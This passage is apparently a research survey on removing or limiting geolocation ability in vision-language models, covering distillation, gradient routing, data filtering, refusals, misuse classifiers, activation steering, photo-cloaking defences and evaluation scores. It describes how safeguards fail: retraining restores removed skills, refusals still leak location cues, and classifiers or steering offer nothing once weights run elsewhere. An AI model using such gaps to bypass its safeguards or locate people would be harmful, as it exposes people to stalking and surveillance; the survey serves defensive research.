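N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the suppressed model to destroy. With α = 0 the student starts as the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. The student then learns to imitate the suppressed model until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the permitted skill or completes one pass through the training data.

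More damage made the skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication, α had to reach about 0.55 before it helped much, perhaps because multiplication shares more with addition than Korean shares with English. At the strongest settings, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data. Lee and colleagues count compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher.

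The trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance was less favourable on a realistic model. The researchers applied a mild version (α = 0.25) to Gemma 2 2B to remove hazardous knowledge. Relearning was slower in every setting, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

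Distillation suits a VLM that already has the skill, and it needs few labels. A developer would label a sample of street photos for the suppression step and could leave the rest of the training images unlabelled. The difficult part would be suppressing the skill thoroughly in the teacher. If the teacher refused to name Mexico City when asked directly but still mentioned the city in captions, the student would learn to do the same.

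The student would also need a new vision encoder. Many VLMs reuse an existing one, such as CLIP's, and keeping it would pass on all the location information in its vectors. Training a new encoder to match the old one's vectors would do the same, so the student would have to learn from the teacher's written answers alone. That would cost far more than fine-tuning. However, many developers already distill their models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them, suppressing geolocation in the large model first would add little to the cost.

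### Giving the skill its own weights

Distillation discards a skill after a model has learned it. "Gradient Routing" (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that confines a skill to a chosen part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part later. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the update signals by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen data changes only chosen weights.

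In their main unlearning test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They used gradient routing, which involved adding neurons to some layers, steering the learning from words in those stories towards the new neurons, and deleting these neurons afterwards. When every forest story was labelled, leaving those stories out of training gave the most lasting removal. When only some were labelled, gradient routing worked better than leaving out the labelled ones, but the model got worse at other stories as more data was routed.

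The paper attributes the advantage to an effect called absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features about forests in the extra neurons. Those features also help the model predict unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less error to drive the same learning elsewhere in the network.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained a language model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one dimension of the internal vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed none of them. This is encouraging for geolocation, since nobody could label every place name. But the researchers didn't choose what else the dimension picked up. If routing place names also drew in knowledge of Spanish or jacarandas, deleting the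 reserved weights would remove that knowledge too.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The older method blocks the signal as it passes backwards through the network, which disturbs the learning of other weights and still lets some forbidden data change weights outside the reserved part. SGTM computes all the updates normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block and treats training text differently depending on its label.

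| Training text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target skill | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other material | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already been trained to work without them, because they were off during training on text labelled as other material.

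An initial test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The model had 64 million parameters, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block reserved for Spanish. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a poor classifier. When a fifth was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leaked share was smaller in larger models, across sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled Spanish.

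This tolerance came with weaker performance in English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after four fifths of its training.

A larger experiment, on English Wikipedia, comes closer to testing the removal of a diffuse skill. Shilov and colleagues targeted biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and used labels from Wikipedia's own imperfect topic classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The SGTM model did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the weakly filtered one. On general topics, it matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both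 figures).

They then retrained the models on a mix of biology and other articles until each was as good at biology as a model that had never lost it.

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may arise because the SGTM model is slightly worse overall. Its learning curve met that of a weakly filtered model, stopped early at the same general ability, in the later stages.

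Shilov and colleagues say the main limits of their work are that the models were tiny by current standards and that the scores measure how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect what it can do. Later experiments used larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module gave results close to those of data filtering. Their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, so it simulates an attacker with few resources. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.

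One advantage of removable modules is that the same training run yields models with and without the skill, so a company could keep geolocation for investigators who verify war footage and leave it out of the public chatbot.

Labelling whole examples, as SGTM does, would work badly for street photos. If a photo of a street in Mexico City counted as target data, its whole caption, including the words "jacaranda" and "pharmacy", would train only the weights that the developer later deletes. The developer would have to route each word separately instead, as Cloud and colleagues did, so that "Mexico City" trains the weights to be deleted and "jacaranda" trains the rest.

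### Leaving the skill out of the training data

A model that is never trained on the relevant data has nothing to unlearn. The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help somebody make a weapon. One filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or between 8% and 9% of documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which kept about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

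The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and no better than guessing when they couldn't see the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the knowledge.

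The protection failed when the prompt included the relevant information. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstracts. A VLM without geolocation skill could likewise use a web search or a guidebook page, and search already accounts for a good part of the precision that Shi and colleagues measured.

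Protection against retraining may also depend partly on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good data, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they drew on. Photos with coordinates cost almost nothing, and Locatelli and colleagues drew 200,000 of them from Flickr to fit their probes. Even if a model with geolocation data filtered out resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, an attacker would have to pay for little more than computing time.

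O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. Geolocation draws on precise knowledge, such as the look of one district of Lima, which few photos show, but also on general patterns, such as the link between vegetation and latitude, which is present in nearly every outdoor photo.

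Dropping whole documents also wastes their harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens to try to keep language models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, a fairly closely related field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the researchers only excluded these tokens from the training loss. In the other, they also replaced them with a placeholder so the model couldn't see them.

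Hiding the tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Dropping whole documents only made it as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but they were only slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. To regain medical ability, the model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU.

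When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by hiding more text and training a larger model, but the more aggressive filters made models worse at everything. The classifier also detects text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through the English documents it was trained on.

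### Which data teaches geolocation

For Korean or biology, a classifier can tell fairly reliably whether a piece of text belongs to the target. For geolocation, the target includes more than photos whose captions name a place. The caption "the view from our hotel, five minutes from the Zócalo" identifies Mexico City without naming it, and a phone number on a van or a supermarket's logo can also reveal where a photo was taken. Even the language of a caption is a weak label, since Spanish captions accompany Mexican photos more often than Kenyan ones.

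A model can learn part of the geolocation skill without labels. Locatelli and colleagues could read a good deal of location information from the vectors of vision-only models, which are trained without captions. Filtering all location information out of the training text would therefore not remove that part of the skill.

The bluntest approach is to drop all outdoor photos. This would probably remove a far larger share of the data than *Deep Ignorance* did, and would leave few images of streets, trees or shopfronts to train on. The strict filter on Wikipedia caused a milder version of this problem, because dropping the subjects next to biology made the model disproportionately worse at them. Removing place names from ordinary text would be as damaging, since the model could no longer follow the news, explain a war or help somebody plan a trip. In the Wikipedia experiment, geography was part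 of the general knowledge the researchers wanted to keep.

Filtering individual tokens is a more sensible compromise. For a photo captioned "Jacarandas in bloom outside a pharmacy in Mexico City", a developer could hide "Mexico City" and train on the photo with the rest of the caption, so that the model learns what jacarandas and pharmacies look like. The developer would leave text without images unfiltered. The model would still learn from that text that Mexico City has jacarandas, but it would not learn from captions what the city's streets look like.

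Such a model could still use the jacarandas and the Spanish sign to narrow the location to a few cities, and it might know from text where a named shop is. It would lack what can be learned only from labelled photos, such as how one district's paving or lamp posts look. Its accuracy within 1 km on streets without signs would probably fall most, and its accuracy at identifying the country would fall least. The developer would also have to decide whether to keep landmark names in captions. Keeping "Eiffel Tower" would let the model work out the location from what it has learned from text, but removing the name would leave it unable to tell tourists what they are looking at.

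### Which results carry over to images

These techniques depend little on text. Vision encoders such as CLIP's have the same kinds of attention heads and feed-forward layers as language models, so a developer could reserve some of them for geolocation or distil into new ones. The finding that a skill can survive even when a model's outputs match those of a model without it probably also applies to vision models, since Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers kept traces of pictures they seemed to have unlearned.

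There is little direct evidence from images. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder that received only the half for 5 to 9 drew nearly the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4. This is impressive because a network trained on one group of digits can normally redraw the other quite well, so the two groups must share many features. They did something similar with a classifier of small photos. Cao and colleagues' version of CLIP, trained without images of text, is a larger example of filtering, but text is much easier to detect in an image than location is.

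None of these experiments removed a visual skill from a VLM by distillation, routing or filtering and then tried to retrain it. The language results also come from data that is fairly easy to separate. Korean sentences are easy to tell from English ones, and even medicine and biology mostly use different tokens. In a street photo, the same pixels that show a jacaranda also help to place the photo in Mexico City. Hiding words in the caption changes the text the model learns to produce about those pixels, but the model still has to learn to recognize what they show.

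Researchers could test how much that matters by training two small CLIP-like models on the same captioned photos, one with the place names hidden. They could then compare how well each model locates new streets and how fast each learns to do so from labelled examples. The model trained with hidden names would also be an approximate reference model, which work on unlearning geolocation has so far lacked.

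## What deployed systems show about geolocation

Models in public use are a poor substitute for that experiment, because they differ in far more than the place names in their training captions. But tests on them show how good they have become at geolocation, and comparing them gives weak evidence about how closely that skill depends on general ability.

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which models had to locate 6,000 Flickr photos without metadata or tools such as image search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, balanced the photos across continents and left out images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. In the table, Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other models are Anthropic's.

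| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, yet Kimi placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. It nearly matched Opus 5 at that distance, even though its median error was twice as large. Models can evidently be equally good at coarse location but differ a lot at precise location, which fits the GeoTrace finding that the two rely on different cues.

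Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos, but its comparison with people is limited because no people tried to locate the same photos. Anthropic instead used published figures from 458 duels in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players place Street View scenes on a map. Players in the top division, the best 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km, and those in the much lower Gold Division had a median error of 1,714 km. The players could turn and move around in each scene, which made their task easier. The models were given Flickr photos, which often show sights that people travel to see, and this may have helped them.

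Georgia Tech (2026) describes a fairer contest, in which people and models worked on the same images. A team that included the GeoGuessr world champion, Radu Casapu, scored 96%, and the best model scored 90%. The models, which included GPT-5, are older than the ones Anthropic tested, so the experts may since have lost their lead.

Memorised photos could also have inflated Anthropic's results, because the Flickr collection is public. The company repeated the test on photos from after the models' training cutoff and found a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) avoided the problem by using 52 photos that had never appeared online. They work for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that often has to work out where photos were taken. They included some deliberately hard photos and asked each model for a single pair of coordinates.

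Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos (19%) within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. The 19% is close to Anthropic's figures for its stronger models. Postma and Ramalho stress that no model came close to finding the exact spot every time, so a journalist still has to check the answer.

### Does the skill rise with general ability?

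If geolocation used only general vision and knowledge, it should improve whenever they do, and much of the evidence fits this. Anthropic thinks the jump in geolocation from Opus 5 to the Mythos models came from better world knowledge and vision. In its example, Mythos 5 correctly identified a pub in a photo, the Stag's Head, as being in Cape Town. A more famous pub of that name in New Zealand misled Sonnet 5, which chose Wellington, and Opus 5, which chose Melbourne.

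This explanation is an impression, and Anthropic reports no experiment that tests it. The example is also weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems, because it depended partly on a sign, which looks like the easiest kind of cue to separate from general competence.

James Hays, one of the researchers behind the contest with Casapu, told Georgia Tech that VLMs are good at geolocation "even when they're not trained to be good at it". If he is right, the skill comes from data and features that also serve other purposes, and a developer can't avoid it just by skipping a special training stage. On *GeoGuessBench*, a small anonymous benchmark with a perfect score of 5,000, Claude models ranked in the expected order, with 3,304 for Haiku 4.5, 3,739 for Sonnet 4.5 and 4,461 for the larger Opus 4.6.

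More capable models are not always better at geolocation, however. Opus 5 did better overall than either Mythos model at writing software to steer a simulated drone, but it was much worse at locating photos. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints a Bellingcat test from August 2025 in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did considerably worse than the company's older o4-mini-high. Shown a city street with skyscrapers in the background, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. GPT-5.2 also scored below the older GPT-4o and o3 on GeoGuessBench. If geolocation can weaken while a company's models improve at most other things, it may be separable from general ability.

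But these comparisons have many confounds:

- **Sample size.** Bellingcat's 2025 test used only 20 photos.
- **Time spent reasoning.** GPT-5 answered faster than its predecessor. On GeoGuessBench, GPT-5.2 took about 3 seconds and o3 about 10.
- **Software around the model.** Google's AI Mode runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, yet it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research tool in the same Bellingcat test.
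- **Choice of photos.** *Where on Earth?* (2025), a comparison of 13 VLMs, found that scores were up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. Web search and reasoning didn't always help when a photo had few clues.
- **Training.** Companies rarely disclose what data they used, and a newer model may have learned to be more guarded about locations.

A comparison in *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the apparent decline. The paper tested eight models on photos that earlier researchers had collected to study doxxing, the publication of someone's private details. GPT-5 named the right state for 91.3% of the photos and the right city for 32.2%, compared with 72.4% and 28.6% for o3. The drop that Bellingcat saw may therefore have come from ChatGPT's settings, the particular photos or chance, and it is too uncertain to show that geolocation can weaken by itself.

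Anthropic's results on text hint that the differences between models are mostly visual. The company had six models use a search tool to estimate where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. Median errors ranged from about 20 km to 31 km, compared with 37 km to 385 km for photos. This evidence is also weak, because the search tool may have narrowed the differences between models.

The text results also show that a VLM could still infer location from text after losing visual geolocation. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 users within 1 km of home. Most of these users had mentioned specific places, such as a street or a university hall, but 17 gave away their location only through clues such as slang, transit lines and local events. A caption or chat history could similarly reveal where a photo was taken.

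### Refusals and misuse classifiers

Providers have mostly tried to control when a model uses the skill. They train models to refuse some requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen for misuse. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse.

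PetaPixel objects that this policy doesn't cover ordinary photos. It cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a stalker could learn enough from a photo without asking for anything "private or sensitive". o3 correctly guessed the location of a beach from a picture that showed only sand, waves and a cloudy sky.

Models that refuse to locate a photo may still reveal a lot. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to locate photos. Claude complied with only 29% of direct requests for coordinates, but over 94% of the two models' refusals described the visual cues to the location in detail and withheld only the final answer. The models also generated an average of more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning per refused request. The researchers conclude that training had taught the models to withhold the location but not to stop working it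 out.

This is a clear case of suppression, and it shows that the argument from description applies to real products. Refusals were also unreliable in further tests.

Providers differ in how often their models refuse to geolocate photos. In Bellingcat's test on 52 photos, Postma and Ramalho list five refusals, none of them from the newer Claude models. The commercial geolocation tool GeoSeer declined four photos, and a Mistral model declined one for lack of information. Opus 4.5, however, had often refused requests from Wang, Li and colleagues. The photos and the wording of the requests may explain the difference.

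Misuse classifiers monitor how people use a model. Anthropic says its staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The new classifiers that Anthropic describes alongside its photo test detect requests about weapons development. The company expects them to make mistakes because the same engineering has harmless uses.

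Geolocation requests are probably harder to screen than requests for help with weapons. A request to locate a beach reads the same whether it comes from a stalker or somebody sorting old holiday photos. A classifier would have to detect patterns, such as one account asking about many photos of the same person, and a stalker with a single photo would not produce such a pattern.

Retraining can remove a model's refusals, and classifiers offer no protection once the model runs on someone else's computer. Wang, Li and colleagues tested only commercial models because they thought open ones couldn't yet locate users' photos precisely. The open model Kimi K3 located 16.7% of photos to within 1 km, which suggests that this is no longer true.

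### Steering how precisely a model answers

Refusing to locate photos is too crude, because the appropriate amount of detail depends on the photo. Most people would want a model to name a famous tower but say much less about the view from a stranger's bedroom. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adjust the amount of detail while the model runs, without changing its weights. They used 1,198 photos that people had sorted into three levels. At level A, the model should reveal nothing as specific as a country. At level B, it may name the country or city, and at level C, the exact place.

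The method first estimates the right level for the photo. It takes the model's internal vector h at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and computes

u = (h − h̄) · a

Here h̄ is the average of such vectors, and a is a direction along which level A photos tend to score highest and level C photos lowest. Two cut-offs on u divide the photos into the three levels.

As the model writes its answer, the method adds a steering vector to the internal vectors in one layer. For level A photos, it adds α_A (μ_A − μ_B), which makes answers vaguer, and for level C photos, it adds α_C (μ_C − μ_B), which makes them more precise. The method does not steer answers for level B photos. Each μ is the average internal vector over earlier answers at that level of detail, and each α sets the strength of the steering.

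Chen and colleagues tested this on four small open models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers with the right level of detail, then the percentage that were too precise.

| Model | Unmodified | Privacy policy in prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 / 23.0 | 39.5 / 18.1 | 51.4 / 19.3 | 54.1 / 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3 / 43.6 | 48.8 / 41.7 | 64.2 / 13.2 | 58.5 / 30.7 |
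| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7 / 40.7 | 35.4 / 23.9 | 60.5 / 12.3 | 54.3 / 28.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.0 / 26.2 | 37.6 / 17.4 | 48.6 / 28.0 | 54.1 / 18.8 |

Steering clearly improved on the unmodified models and on always giving the vaguest answer, which would have been right for about 40% of these photos. Putting a privacy policy in the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. In Llama, far fewer answers were too precise, but the share that were too vague rose from 20.6% to 40.7%. Fine-tuning did better than steering on two of the four models.

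Both steps of the method make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level, the share of appropriate answers rose only to between 65% and 74%, so steering often failed to produce an answer at that level. The method did worse on a second set of photos, even after they refitted it to them. Steering raised accuracy in all four models there, but only to between 30% and 44%. Always giving the vaguest answer would have scored about 64%, because most of those photos called for it.

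Steering did little damage to general ability. Across three standard tests of visual question answering, the loss was under 3 percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and 4.29 points in the other. Fine-tuning could do much more harm. On questions about everyday photos, InstructBLIP scored 43.9% after fine-tuning and 75.0% when steered. Each test had only about 200 questions, though, so a 3-point difference is about six answers. None of the tests focuses on the skills closest to geolocation, such as identifying plants or describing buildings.

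Steering does not change the weights, so the model keeps the whole skill and uses it to give a more exact answer for level C photos. This could suit a provider that wants to help tourists without exposing people's homes. However, anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering, and the adaptive switch for CLIP's reading heads has the same weakness.

### Editing the photo instead of the model

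People who post photos cannot control the models that strangers use, but they can change the photos before posting them. Some defences, such as GeoShield, add a pattern of small changes that confuses models. Two papers from 2026 each use the name GeoCloak for a method that also edits the visible clues.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, noticed that the most revealing clue is often a small thing in the background. In one of their photos it is a sign on the floor in Khmer, which places the scene in Cambodia. Their version is agentic, meaning that AI models plan and carry out the steps themselves:

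1. One agent lists the clues in the photo, ranks them and guesses the location.
2. A second agent edits the clues and adds a confusing pattern where that might help.
3. The system undoes an edit if it changes the main objects or makes the photo look too different.
4. The process repeats until the first agent guesses wrong or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model that Wu and colleagues tested, named the right city for 51.3% of the original photos, 33.2% of those protected by GeoShield and 13.8% of those the researchers edited. Across all models and prompting methods, their edits reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 9.9%. People rated the quality of the edited photos at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 2.53 for GeoShield's. Wu and colleagues excluded photos dominated by famous landmarks, reasoning that anyone who posts such a photo probably doesn't mind revealing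 the place.

Protection at the country level took a median of 8.3 minutes and cost 32 cents per photo, which is a lot for someone sharing an album. The user also has to tell the system where the photo was taken, so if the agents run on a company's servers, the company learns the location the user wants to hide.

GeoCloak, by Xu, Dong and colleagues, makes three versions of a photo by removing a clue, replacing it or adding a false one, then keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest. These edits cut GPT-5's accuracy at naming the city from 32.2% to 9.5%, but at naming the country only from 98.8% to 83.4%. Painting over signs also reduced accuracy much more for precise location than for coarse location.

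In one example from Xu, Dong and colleagues, a model placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and its explanation relied mainly on a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. When the researchers removed the shopfront from the image, the model gave the same city and cited other clues. When they added a plaque to José Martí, it changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida. Unlearning could run into the same problem as removing the shopfront, because a model that has forgotten one kind of cue may still be able to use the others.

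A model's explanation is weak evidence of which cues it used. When experts in the Georgia Tech project checked models' reasoning, they found invented details that happened to support the right answer. Hays suspects the models recognise a place from many things at once and produce reasons afterwards. How a guess changes when the photo is edited is more trustworthy evidence, and it also points to many overlapping cues.

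Wang, Li and colleagues used an image generator to make subtler changes, which shift a photo's features towards those of a false location. The changes cut the share of photos located within 1 km to below 5% for all five commercial models they tested. None of these methods can protect copies of a photo that are already online. Editing a street sign also falsifies the photo, which could mislead a journalist who relies on it as evidence.

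### Reasons to keep the skill and reasons to remove it

The people who gain from geolocation include rescuers and reporters. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by PetaPixel, mentions emergency response and accessibility, and Wang, Li and colleagues mention disaster response and navigation. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026), which deals with written reports rather than photos, explains that when software gets locations wrong, the people in those places can become less visible to crisis analysts. Existing tools make more of these errors in poorer regions.

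The new models mainly save journalists time. Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, who compares the models to an electric whisk replacing a hand whisk, "the same job done quicker". Higgins adds that somebody still has to check the result.

The speed also makes the skill dangerous. Anthropic argues that much of people's protection from tracking comes from the cost of paying an analyst rather than from secrecy, and that cheap models remove that protection. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists likely harms, including covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and threats against women. It also warns that people may speak and assemble less freely if any photo can reveal where they were. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a man who assaulted a Japanese pop idol after using selfies to work out where the victim lived.

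Some governments already use general-purpose models for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant to Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile-phone data, and an office in China that produced thousands of investigations a month. These cases didn't depend on identifying where photos were taken, so unlearning geolocation would not have prevented them.

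Helpful and harmful uses of geolocation often require the same precision. Rescue teams and stalkers both need the exact street. Limiting a model to naming the country would prevent most of the harm to individuals, but it would also make the model nearly useless to rescuers and investigators. A tourist curious about a picture in a magazine would lose much less. This strengthens the case for removable modules, which would let a provider reserve the full skill for users it has checked.

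If public chatbots lost the skill, police could still buy specialised geolocation tools. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reports that Raven, formerly called GeoSpy, lets police identify which property on Airbnb or the housing site Zillow appears in a single indoor photo. Unlearning would therefore mainly protect people from strangers who only have access to a chatbot.

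## How to measure what remains and what was lost

A developer who wants to offer even that limited protection has to show that the skill is gone and that the model's other abilities are intact. Nobody seems to have unlearned geolocation yet, so there is no standard test for it. Testers would have to build one from research on geolocation, unlearning and models with hidden abilities.

### Choosing a score

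The best-known score comes from GeoGuessr. The company doesn't publish its formula, but Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, worked it out while building a system that could play the game:

score = 5000 · e^(−d / 1492.7)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the guess and the true location. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves roughly every 1,035 km.

| Error | Score |
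|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
| 500 km | 3,577 |
| 5,000 km | 175 |

When a model's error grows from 500 m to 5 km, its score drops by only 15 points, even though the guess may have moved from the right street to the wrong side of town. If the error grows to 50 km, the score is still only about 3% lower than at 500 m. The formula suits a game played on a world map, but it barely reflects the loss that matters most for privacy.

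The score's constant also varies. It is smaller for smaller maps, and papers use different values even for the world map. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) uses 1,805 for the world and 615 for China. A guess that is 1,000 km off earns 2,559 points with a constant of 1,492.7 and 2,873 with 1,805, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Postma and Ramalho used the GeoGuessr score only to check whether models found the general area. For precision they added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal credit for every tenfold reduction in error, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m. This measures precise skill much better, but it is still an average, so a model that lost its exact guesses and got better at picking the continent could keep the same score. The median has a different weakness. If a model places a quarter of its photos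 within 1 km, all of those could slip to 20 km without changing a median of 40 km.

Distance thresholds are the most useful measure for unlearning. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* uses 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km to stand for street, city, region, country and continent. Somebody might word an unlearning request in the same terms. If a model may name the country but not the city, the share of its guesses within 25 km of the true location should fall, and the share within 750 km should not. However, the 1 km threshold treats a miss of 1.1 km the same as a miss of 10,000 km. Anthropic's chart *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* avoids this problem by plotting the share of guesses within every distance, and an unlearning test could do the same for the model before and after unlearning.

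### Photos, baselines and chance

Testers should take their own photos and keep them offline. With public photos, some of the original model's correct answers may come from pictures it memorized, and the drop in score after unlearning may only mean that it has forgotten those pictures. Some of the photos should come from countries outside the forget set.

When testers have to use public images, they can compare a model's scores on images it is more likely to have seen in training with its scores on images it is less likely to have seen. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 23 VLMs explore Street View scenes by turning, zooming and moving. Some scenes came from broadcast world-championship rounds, which the models might have seen in training, and the researchers picked others themselves. The models ranked almost identically on the two sets, and 19 of them did better on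 the researchers' own locations, so exposure to the broadcasts probably didn't inflate the scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the models remembered the Street View images themselves.

Even a model that ignores the photo will get some answers right, because people take more photos in some places than in others. Anthropic's test on Twitter users included a baseline that always guessed New York. That baseline's median error was only 727 km because so many of the users lived there. For photos, testers could find the single location that works best as a constant guess on a separate set, then report how often that guess succeeds at each threshold. A model that has supposedly lost the skill may still get some answers right by guessing common places.

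Small samples cause trouble when success is rare. If the true rate is p and there are n independent photos, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 5%, a test with 300 photos has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 2.5% and 7.5%. The standard error would be 3 points with 52 photos, as in Bellingcat's test, and 0.3 points with 6,000, as in Anthropic's. A model that places none of 300 photos within 1 km could still have a true rate of about 1%. Ten photos of the same street give less information than ten photos of different streets.

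### When a model gives no answer

Missing answers can make a model look far less able than it is. In Mao and colleagues' tests, 46% of attempts at championship locations scored zero, mostly because the model never gave a final guess. Some models used up their 40 steps, and others replied that they didn't know, although any guess would have earned points.

A model can score low because it leaves photos unanswered, as well as because it lacks skill. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points on the researchers' own locations, but 4,324 on the ones it answered. GPT-5.4, which answered every time, averaged 4,221. GPT-5.2's higher figure may overstate its skill, because it may have answered only the easier cases. Testers should therefore report the share of unanswered photos separately and then press the model for a guess on every photo.

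Measured geolocation skill also depends on the form of answer a test requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each named the right street, city, state or country in 47.5% of the tasks that asked for a name. When asked for the coordinates of championship locations, Gemini averaged 594 points and Claude 2,649. A tester who asked only for coordinates would have badly underestimated Gemini's ability to identify places.

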